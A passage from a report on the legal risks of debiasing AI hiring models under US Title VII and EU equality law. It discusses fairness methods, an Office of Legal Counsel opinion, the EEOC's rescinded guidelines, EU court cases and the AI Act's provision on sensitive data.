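| LEACE | Yes | No |
| Counterfactually fair predictor from the law school study | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-off for each group | Yes | Yes |

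The last two are the hardest to defend. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Because the law school predictor corrects for race and sex, it can give different predictions for two students with identical records. In hiring, that could easily count as adjusting scores by race, even though the purpose is to correct unfairness.

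Scholars disagree about methods that use the protected attribute only during development. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account while building a model is not always disparate treatment, because removing an unfair feature of a model does not give anyone a racial preference. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Ho and Xiang argue that courts will probably see many fairness methods as affirmative action, which would put those methods at serious legal risk.

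*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) describes a hiring model that is given the length of applicants' hair, which is irrelevant to the job, but not their sex. Training the model to select more women leads it to favour long hair, which helps men with long hair and hurts women with short hair. Leaving sex out of the inputs therefore doesn't stop the model from treating people differently by a proxy for it.

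The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than Ho and Xiang, saying that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could cover adversarial training aimed at demographic parity. This is not settled law, because part of the support the Office cites is a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. But employers who get it wrong now have less protection. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the EEOC withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines effective 6 July 2026, so employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defence.

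The purpose of debiasing is probably the best guide to its legal risk. If a model gives the same résumé a lower score under a Black-sounding name, training it to ignore the name stops it from treating applicants differently by race. This resembles a blind audition, which the opinion lists among presumptively job-related procedures. Raising λ until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 is much riskier, because the employer is then aiming for a racial outcome.

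A model that favours women or Black applicants also creates legal risk, because Title VII protects men and White people too. Several recent language models slightly favour women or Black applicants in hiring tests. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard in disparate-treatment cases. The Office of Legal Counsel would apply the same principle to disparate impact. An employer should therefore correct a gap regardless of which group it favours.

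### The European Union

The EU's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Regardless of intent, EU equality directives forbid an apparently neutral practice that would particularly disadvantage people of a certain race, sex, religion, age or sexual orientation, or people with a disability. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a less discriminatory model would serve the employer just as well, it is hard to call the existing one necessary, so the question of alternatives arises as part of the employer's defence.

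EU law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' service, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not appear large enough on its face to be evidence of discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be if it persisted over a long period.

The EU's AI Act addresses one obstacle to debiasing. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, health and sexual orientation, though not sex or age in the same way. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include résumé screeners, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Providers must also limit access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have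 corrected the bias.

This permission lets a provider use the data, but the resulting adjustment may still be unlawful. EU equality law allows positive action within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that left room to consider each candidate individually. A model that automatically adds points for one group would be closer to the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*.

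An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk recruitment systems, including checks of training data for bias, until 2 December 2027. The ban on indirect discrimination already applies to employers that use these systems.
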